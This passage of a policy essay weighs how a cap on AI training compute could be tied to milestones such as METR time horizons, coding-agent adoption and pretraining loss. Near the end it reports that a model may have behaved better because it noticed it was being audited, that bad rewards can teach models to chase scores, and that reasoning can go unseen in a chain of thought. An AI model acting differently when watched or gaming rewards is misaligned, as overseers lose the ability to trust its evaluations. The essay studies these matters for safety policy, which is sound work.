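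If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold each year, it would use up a tenfold margin in 1.8 years. Without any margin, a cap that at first allowed one-hour agents would allow eight-hour agents 3.6 years later. With the elasticity held at 0.454, that time would be about seven years at the low end of the interval for algorithmic progress and 15 months at the high end. The model links algorithmic progress to experiments, so a cap on large training runs alone would not necessarily slow it down.

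The models that crossed the two marks appear to fit these numbers poorly. Opus 4.6 has a horizon about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which should have required about 240 times as much effective compute, but its estimated training compute is only about twice as high. Algorithms would have had to improve 120-fold in a year to make up the difference, three times the top of the interval. Measurement error could explain much of this. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, at the bottom of its own interval, the improvement would be about 20-fold, which fits. The compute estimates could also be wrong. But developers were also doing far more reinforcement learning on software tasks, and a relationship fitted to earlier models may no longer hold.

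The 97 and the 35 are also rough for other reasons. The elasticity comes from only two model families, both from 2024. Even GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes that year, so any conclusion about eight hours is a long extrapolation. Most of the horizons used to estimate the elasticity are also imputed from models' overall benchmark scores, using METR's method of assuming that β is 0.6 and finding the horizon that would produce each score. Whitfill and colleagues did test the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would.

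The line also flattens slightly at the top. A more flexible curve, in which the elasticity falls as compute rises, explains 97 percent of the variation. If that curve is right, moving from an hour to a day takes more than 97 times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with a power law but not decisive. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research enough to remove the compute bottleneck. If that happened, a fixed cap would lose its effect sooner.

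For setting a cap, the conversion is best used to compare milestones at a single date. It shows that the choice between an hour and a day, or between 50 and 80 percent, would matter enormously if only compute improved agents. But the first one-day model came a year after the first one-hour model, and most of the gain seems to have come from something other than compute.

### Clean tasks and real jobs

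METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. In the original paper, agents did much worse on "messy" tasks with less structure. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The project maintainers who rejected about half of the passing SWE-bench patches were also judging the whole result.

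The human times have a related upward bias because METR's workers are new to each project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the code would need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day's work for an experienced employee, and a regulator who wanted the milestone to mean a full day of that employee's work would have to set it above eight hours.

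Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4 completed a little under half of OSWorld's two-minute desktop jobs, so its horizon for such work was probably between one and two minutes, compared with 75 minutes on METR's original suite.

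In some domains, human time is too weak a guide to difficulty for a time horizon to mean much. When METR extended the method to other benchmarks, it set aside those on which, for most models, each doubling of human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding, where METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success.

Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work, and these are far lower than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their models complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports his estimates as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is loose, because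 Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of capability, and employees may have given the models some impossible tasks. Still, if the milestone were one hour at 80 percent on this kind of work, neither company's models would have reached it, so there would be no calibration point yet.

Models have also fallen short in other tests of realistic work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas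 a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A tool-only advocate does not need to wait for models to pass such tests. An agent that can do a day's worth of work on well-specified software or hacking tasks is already what the cap is meant to prevent, even if it has poor judgment about which research to pursue. The one-day mark therefore describes the danger better. But the one-hour mark is better measured, and using it instead makes little difference to the cap because the first models to pass the two marks differ only about twofold in estimated compute.

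The model that reaches either time horizon with the least training compute is harder to identify. METR tests only some models, giving priority to those that matter to its assessments of autonomy risks, and warns against treating its list as complete. Its log to May 2026 includes a few open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but none added after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A regulator could estimate smaller models' horizons from their other scores, but this would only restate those scores in different units. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored within two points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, so an estimate from that test would give it nearly the same horizon at about a hundredth of the compute. To find the least compute behind a one-hour or one-day agent, someone would have to run the small models on METR's long tasks.

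## Adoption: when programmers handed work to coding agents

Somebody chooses the tasks in every benchmark, and agents that do well on tidy tasks often disappoint on real ones. Adoption avoids this problem. Programmers who pay for an agent judge it on their own work and at its real price, and they have to check its output and fix its mistakes. If they keep paying and hand over more work, the agent is presumably useful to them. Adoption is also harder to game, because a company can train a model to do well on a benchmark but would struggle to fool thousands of customers for a year.

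The milestone has to count only cases where programmers hand a whole task to a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It has to leave out lighter help such as completing lines of code, which programmers have used AI for since 2021 and which tool-only advocates don't object to. Adoption also has no natural pass mark comparable to the students' score on OSWorld, so any threshold is arbitrary.

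### Counting traces on GitHub

Many agents leave traces in the projects they work on. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) used these traces to survey 128,018 active GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits (saved sets of changes). They looked for instruction files that agents read, such as CLAUDE.md, and for commits or pull requests that name an agent as author or co-author. They checked about 400 examples of each kind of trace by hand and found very few clear errors.

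On 21 February 2026, 12.1 percent of the projects contained or referred to agent files. Another 10.1 percent had only marked commits or pull requests, bringing the total to 22.2 percent. The true share is probably higher, because users can turn the marks off. Only 61 percent of the projects with agent files also had marked commits, and if marks reveal agent use at the same rate in projects without such files, the total rises to 28.7 percent. The same team's earlier estimate, for mid-October 2025, was 15 to 19 percent (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*). If the milestone is set at 20 percent of projects, these estimates put it in the winter of 2025–26.

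That standard is lenient, since a single file is enough for a project to count. The share of commits is a stricter measure. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code accounted for 0.7 percent of public GitHub commits in the last week of September 2025 and 4.5 percent in mid-March 2026, when all AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5 percent. In February, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos predicted in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (2026) that Claude Code alone would exceed 20 percent by the end of the year. That now looks unlikely. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an automated index, puts Claude Code at 3.8 million commits a week in late November, which would be under 7 percent even if total commits had not grown since March.

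The figures for pull requests are much higher. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports, from GitHub's data, that agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, when the number reached 110 million. Amplifying found agent marks on only 17.8 percent of 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November, but on 30.1 percent of October's pull requests in the 32 programming languages it tracks. GitHub may be able to detect agents that leave no public mark. Amplifying's index also has obvious faults. It lists nine pull requests by Google's agent Jules in the latest week, yet describes Jules as growing 21-fold.

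The measured share of AI-assisted commits depends even more on which projects are counted than on which marks are. The analyst firm RedMonk found declared AI involvement in under 1 percent of commits to 15 large open-source projects in the first half of 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, ran a similar count on 5,682 projects behind widely used software packages and got 4.1 percent for the same months. About half a percentage point of the difference came from looking for more kinds of mark, and three points came from changing the sample. In the larger sample, ten projects supplied 41 percent of the marked commits, and most active projects had none.

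How closely people supervise the work also matters for a tool-only rule. In Amplifying's sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from established projects, 56 percent had no human reviewer other than the author, though the person who launched the agent may have read the code.

### Surveys, revenue and one company's code

Surveys can reach programmers whose agents leave no trace. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveyed about 49,000 developers in mid-2025 and found that 84 percent were using AI tools or planned to. But as O'Laughlin and colleagues point out, only 31 percent used coding agents. If the milestone is half of all developers using agents, it was still some way off, and a survey question about "AI tools" would have dated it years too early.

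Amplifying's *Claude Code* cites Anthropic's February 2026 announcement that Claude Code's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure on 1 January. Business subscriptions had quadrupled over the same weeks. Amplifying adds that weekly users had doubled, though Anthropic did not say how many there were.

Later revenue figures cover whole companies, including chat subscriptions and every other use of the models, so they are less useful for dating the adoption of agents. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July, with OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Codex's output is easier to count than its revenue. Amplifying attributes 5.1 million pull requests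 to Codex's cloud version, and projects merged about 86 percent of them, but work that Codex does on a programmer's own computer carries no public mark.

The most dramatic figures come from inside Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Infobae reported that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public put Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90 percent. Anthropic's employees are unusually keen and skilled users, and they work for the company that sells the product. The figures are therefore better evidence of what determined users could get from the models than of what an ordinary software company would do.

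The table sets an illustrative pass mark for each measure.

| Measure | Pass mark | Date passed |
|---|---|---|
| Active GitHub projects with agent traces | 20% | Between October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Public commits with an AI mark | 5% | About March 2026 |
| Pull requests started by an agent | 25% | Between March and September 2026 |
| Developers who use coding agents | 50% | Not by mid-2025, at 31% |
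| Claude Code's run-rate revenue | $1 billion | Around the start of 2026 |
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | 50% | Between February 2025 and May 2026 |

### Three possible turning points

A regulator could instead look for when adoption sped up. Robbes and colleagues recorded the earliest agent trace in each project and plotted the running total. The curve steepens at the end of February 2025, in mid-May, and, after a slower autumn, at the start of 2026.

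In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the first model to pass the software-repair milestone. Some of the change in the curve may be an artefact, because Claude Code signs its commits by default, and a programmer who switched to it from an agent that left no marks would look like a new adopter.

In May, Anthropic made Claude Code generally available with two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had launched its Codex agent a week earlier, running on a version of o3, and Google opened Jules to the public the same month. Because these releases came so close together, nobody can tell which model changed the rate of adoption.

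The winter surge is the largest of the three, and it seems to come from Claude Code. Nesbitt found 97 commits with Claude Code's signature in December 2025, then 325, 753 and 2,037 in the next three months. Over the same period, signed commits from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, rose only from 1 to 48, and Copilot's from 1 to 2, so programmers in general had not become more willing to declare AI help.

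It is less clear which Claude model drove adoption. O'Laughlin and colleagues credit Opus 4.5, released in November. They published their estimate that Claude Code wrote 4 percent of public commits on 5 February, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the newer model can't explain that figure. But the biggest jump in Nesbitt's data came in March, the first full month when programmers had both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This uncertainty matters little here because the two Opus models have the same compute estimate.

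If the milestone is people relying on agents, winter 2025–26 fits better than either date in 2025. In February 2025 programmers could buy an agent, but few had handed it much work. As with the other milestones, choosing this one changes the date more than the compute figure.

### Use and measured benefit

The argument for adoption depends on people being able to tell whether an agent helps them. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

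The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent). According to Robbes and colleagues, the developers accepted only 44 percent of the code the AI generated and spent 9 percent of their time waiting for it.

This weakens the case for dating the milestone to February 2025, because people were adopting and enjoying these tools while the tools slowed down at least some of their users. The trial was small, however, and its participants knew their code so well that an assistant had little to offer them. A newcomer to the same projects might have gained a good deal. The participants also worked with the AI interactively instead of leaving it to finish whole tasks.

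In August 2025, METR started a second trial, which covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR's February 2026 update reports that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Because both intervals include increases in time, neither result rules out a slowdown.

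METR considers these figures unreliable because adoption had undermined the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

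When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other 60. The true saving is 20 percent. If developers withhold half of the 40, the trial includes 20 tasks that AI speeds up and 60 that it doesn't, and the measured saving falls to 12.5 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the trial data can't establish it.

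The refusals also show a strong preference for AI, since these developers turned down paid work to avoid programming without it, whether or not it would have made them faster. But preference and benefit need to be measured separately, because the first group was so wrong about its own speed.

Anthropic's internal figures show how large the gap can be between the work coding agents take on and the research speedup they bring. In March 2026, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of production code, but the company still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

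Lines of code are an even worse guide. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The October filing gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter. Either the company changed how it counts, or code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months without a comparable rise in engineers' usefulness.

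Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation for why people report larger gains from AI than their companies see. In April 2026 he estimated that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as working 1.6 times faster would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. The same engineers might truthfully say that their current work would take three to 20 times as long without AI, but that work now includes tasks they would have skipped if AI hadn't made them easy. Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is one input among several and experiments also need computing power. His numbers are informed guesses and don't come from a trial.

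Another Anthropic measure comes closer to what tool-only advocates fear. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves caution. Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code in February, but people were still directing nearly all of the work. A milestone based on who leads the work would therefore fall at least half a year later than one based on who writes the code.

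### Why adoption gives a poor compute figure

Adoption is hard to trace back to a training run because, unlike a benchmark score, which measures one model on one day, it builds up over months and for reasons often unrelated to the model.

A coding product can arrive later than the ability it relies on. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved almost half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in October 2024, but Anthropic did not offer a coding agent until February 2025. Within Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer began to rise when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into place, which was partly a change of interface.

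High prices limit adoption of the strongest models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the best AI once cost at most $20 a month, but heavy users of agents now pay $200 a month or hundreds of dollars a day, and providers ration access because they are short of chips. According to the headline of an article Willison discusses, Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users in August 2026 while cheaper tools thrived. A milestone based on market share could therefore miss the most capable model on sale.

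Habit and company policy matter at least as much. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 72 percent of projects started after August 2025 showed agent traces by April 2026, compared with 26 percent of older projects, although programmers on both had the same models to choose from. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because a young project needed 100 commits to enter the sample and agents produce commits quickly. But adoption also varied widely between organisations. Agent files appeared in a quarter of Microsoft's projects, 2 percent of those at the infrastructure company HashiCorp, and all 48 from the home-automation project ioBroker, which switched very quickly.

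Some of the apparent growth in adoption comes from agents signing more of their commits. Amplifying notes that Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month, so its visible output rose sharply without a matching change in use. Unsigned commits can also make adoption look lower than it is. In the newer projects, the median commit that Robbes and colleagues classed as human added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. They think it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more, and suspect that many of these commits came from agents with the signature turned off.

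Even a perfect count of agent use would not show which model did the work. Claude Code kept its name while Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 models and then with Opus 4.5 and its successors. Cursor and Copilot let customers choose among models from several companies. A year's revenue or pull requests can therefore come from half a dozen training runs, and a regulator who wanted one compute figure would have to decide which run's compute to use.

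Laboratories also use their models before anyone else can. In March 2026, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were already answering questions about their output when using it. Second Thoughts points out that for some time after that, only Anthropic's engineers could use the model for ordinary programming. Public adoption data would therefore date its usefulness months too late, and only the developer has the internal data that would date it correctly.

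Most of these delays tie the milestone to later models, which tend to take more compute to train, so the cap would be looser. If the pass mark were a quarter of all pull requests, for example, the milestone would be tied to a model from the spring or summer of 2026, not Opus 4.5.

Adoption is least useful for finding the model that passes the milestone with the least training compute. Programmers compare the agents on sale, so a small open-weight model can be good enough to do useful work and still have few users because a better one costs $20 a month. A cap would remove the stronger models, and programmers who now ignore the small ones might then give them the work they now give the stronger ones.

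## How models from one base can fall on both sides of a milestone

The main objection to calibrating a compute cap to any of these milestones is that training compute and agentic competence often don't rise together. A developer can release a model that fails a milestone and, some months later, release another from the same pretrained base that passes it comfortably. The work in between may take a small fraction of the base's training compute, so a limit on pretraining compute cannot separate the two models.

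### Equal loss, unequal agents

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgrade that many users call Claude 3.6 Sonnet that October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following February. Kaplan published the pretraining loss (prediction error before reinforcement learning) of each. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article, gives 0.279 for all three. But in Anthropic's tests, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the software-repair milestone.

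Kaplan also compared the models on a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, then adjusts both until an S-shaped curve that predicts scores from the gap between them fits the actual scores. A model can therefore have an index score without taking every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes, describes Anthropic's version, which also uses the company's internal benchmarks. Index points have no natural meaning, but Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

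The table gives the loss and index figures from Kaplan's article beside the software-repair scores that developers reported. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 49.0% |
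| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 33.2% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 38.0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 69.1% |

The Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months. If a point on Anthropic's scale about equals one on Epoch's, they kept pace with the whole frontier without any improvement in loss. OpenAI's models gained even more, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

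GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a cap. OpenAI used more compute to pretrain it than o3 and got a lower loss, but it solved only 38 percent of the repairs. A pretraining limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, while a slightly looser one could have blocked GPT-4.5, which was mainly a chat model, and still allowed o3, the better agent.

The pattern may have lasted for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified. He notes that the comparison may be flawed because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Equal loss also doesn't prove equal compute, since better algorithms could have let OpenAI reach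 GPT-4's loss with much less compute. That would make a compute cap even less effective.

### DeepSeek's three models

DeepSeek published enough about its models that we can count FLOP instead of inferring from loss. DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024. R1, built on the same base, scored 49.2 percent a month later, four tasks short of the milestone. V3.1 scored 66.0 percent in August 2025.

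V3's own post-training was tiny, at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. R1 received perhaps a hundred times as much, 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. For V3.1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and pretrained it on another 839 billion tokens, mainly so that it could handle longer inputs. That took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (839 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 6 percent of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek then trained the model to use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, but did not disclose how much compute this took.

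Part of the rise to 66 percent comes from a change of scaffold. DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with the fixed-step scaffold Agentless, and V3.1 with its own agent framework. A March 2025 update of V3 scored 45.4 percent in that framework, so the change of scaffold does not explain about 20 points of the improvement.

The kind of post-training seems to have mattered more than the amount, and a FLOP count measures only the amount. A May 2025 update of R1 scored 57.6 percent with Agentless but only 44.6 percent in the agent framework, slightly below the V3 update that had no long reasoning stage. R1's training had focused on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming contests. This made the model better at working out a repair when software organised the job, but apparently no better at organising the job on its own.

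### More tokens for the same weights

The May update of R1 passes the milestone with one scaffold and fails it with another, even with the same parameters. o3's score on OSWorld varied even more with its scaffold. The number of tokens an agent is allowed to use can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied this limit in its tests.

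AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 percent on two sets of software tasks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. In AISI's own hacking exercises, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model broke through one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

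A test that stops every agent at the same token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured time horizon. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80 percent horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

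Those gains are equivalent to using 50 to 70 times more training compute, according to the relationship between horizons and training compute that Whitfill and colleagues fitted. This conversion is tenuous because they fitted the relationship to other tasks and older models. Extra tokens also don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test that gives agents little chance to check their own work, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

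A cap on training doesn't limit how much is spent running a model, so a permitted model can become a better agent just because tokens get cheaper. Old tests with low token budgets may also have failed models that could have passed with more tokens, which would make the calibration point too high. That error is probably modest for models from 2024 and early 2025, since AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens.

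### Counting, capping or leaving a margin

Defenders of a cap could sensibly count post-training compute in the total, but this would hardly change these cases. It would raise R1's total by a fifth and leave the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost equal. It would matter more for models such as Grok 4, whose reinforcement learning may have doubled the total.

The compute used for reinforcement learning may matter even more in future. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may produce only a single mark for success or failure. The early gains that carried models past the milestones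 took little compute, but if further progress needs very large amounts of reinforcement learning, that compute will show up in a count of the total.

A separate limit on post-training, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would address the problem more directly. Any limit between 6 × 10^21 and 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP would have allowed V3's post-training and blocked R1's. But a developer could relabel some of the work. V3.1's extra 839 billion tokens, for example, could count as late pretraining or as modification of a finished model. Reinforcement learning may also look much like ordinary use to an inspector, because it consists largely of a model generating answers.

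The remaining option is to leave a margin. Its size can be roughly estimated by converting each gain in these cases into the extra compute that would have produced it with unchanged algorithms. The Sonnets' rise from 33.4 to 62.3 percent multiplied the odds of success by 3.3, which corresponds to two doublings of the time horizon on METR's average curve. Each doubling takes 2^2.2, or 4.6, times as much compute, so the whole gain was equivalent to using about 21 times as much.

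| Models compared | Interval | SWE-bench Verified | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (March update) to V3.1 | 5 months | 45.4% to 66.0% | 9-fold |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 33.4% to 62.3% | 21-fold |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 33.2% to 69.1% | 46-fold |

Scaffolds changed along with the models, and METR's average curve may not fit SWE-bench, so these multiples could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The last multiple may be too low, because GPT-4o had a time horizon of about six minutes and o3 had one of at least an hour and a half, a gap that would correspond to several hundred times as much compute.

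The tenfold buffer that Heim and Koessler suggest would therefore cover little more than the DeepSeek gain. A hundredfold margin would cover all three gains in the table and is about the smallest these cases support for a cap meant to last more than a year. Bigger running budgets would require a further allowance, but the two allowances shouldn't simply be multiplied, because reasoning models owe part of their advantage to using more tokens.

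Dividing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by a hundred gives 3.4 × 10^23. That is within the range for gpt-oss-20b, which reached nearly the same repair score six months later, so a hundredfold margin is plausible. But a cap at that level would prohibit the training of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and most of the other chat assistants that tool-only advocates want to keep.

### Limits on loss

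Pachocki would measure what pretraining achieves instead of the compute it uses. His measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o scored 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or 40 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 0.761, which corresponds to 47 percent.

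Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's central proposal that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

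Better pretraining algorithms erode a compute cap but not a loss limit. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above that figure. Older evidence also suggests that loss is a better guide than compute to what a base model can do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same loss performed alike on other tasks even when their sizes and amounts of training data differed.

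But pretraining loss would not have shown the arrival of agents. It stayed flat from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 and from GPT-4o to o3, while the models went from failing the software-repair milestone to passing it. Loss is slightly worse than compute in this respect, since a total FLOP count includes reinforcement learning and pretraining loss does not. This is Kaplan's first objection to Pachocki's limits. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as calling loss a "lower bound" on capability but not an upper one.

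Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or test the model on data in a format it rarely saw in training. These changes needn't harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but think some changes would be hard to classify as cheating.

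Even when companies report perplexity honestly, their figures are comparable only if they use a common test. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this by measuring every company's models on a shared dataset.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining might make models less safe. Developers would put more reinforcement learning into smaller bases, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have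 behaved better because of the audit. Stronger bases also carry a risk, because models built on them can do more reasoning that never appears in their written chain of thought. Still, a compute cap that counts only pretraining would give developers the same incentive to rely on reinforcement learning.

Larsen and colleagues still support loss limits as one part of a larger scheme. Besides gaming, their biggest worry is that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large runs. Progress could then jump if the limit lapsed or someone stole the algorithms, so they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. Under a compute cap, developers could use such discoveries immediately, and capability would rise steadily within the cap. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing bases into a superhuman AI researcher.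 If so, a loss limit adopted now would come too late to stop very capable agents.

### Several measures after training

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. He thinks an index is harder to game than loss, because a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about the scores.

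An index would have shown the arrival of agents much better than compute or loss did. It rose by 10.5 points across the Sonnets and by 22 from GPT-4o to o3. But it mixes agentic skill with everything else the benchmarks cover. On Anthropic's index, o1 is two points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it completed 13 percentage points fewer of the software repairs. A limit at 141 would have stopped o1 and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the better agent. A two-point difference is probably within the index's margin of error, since Epoch AI gives a range of about seven points for Gemini 3 Pro. For a tool-only rule, a direct test of long, unattended tasks would be more precise.

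The measure of AI's effect on research is closest to the harm that Kaplan and Pachocki fear, but it would show agents' competence late. Anthropic estimated that Claude still led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research in February 2026, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the software-repair milestone.

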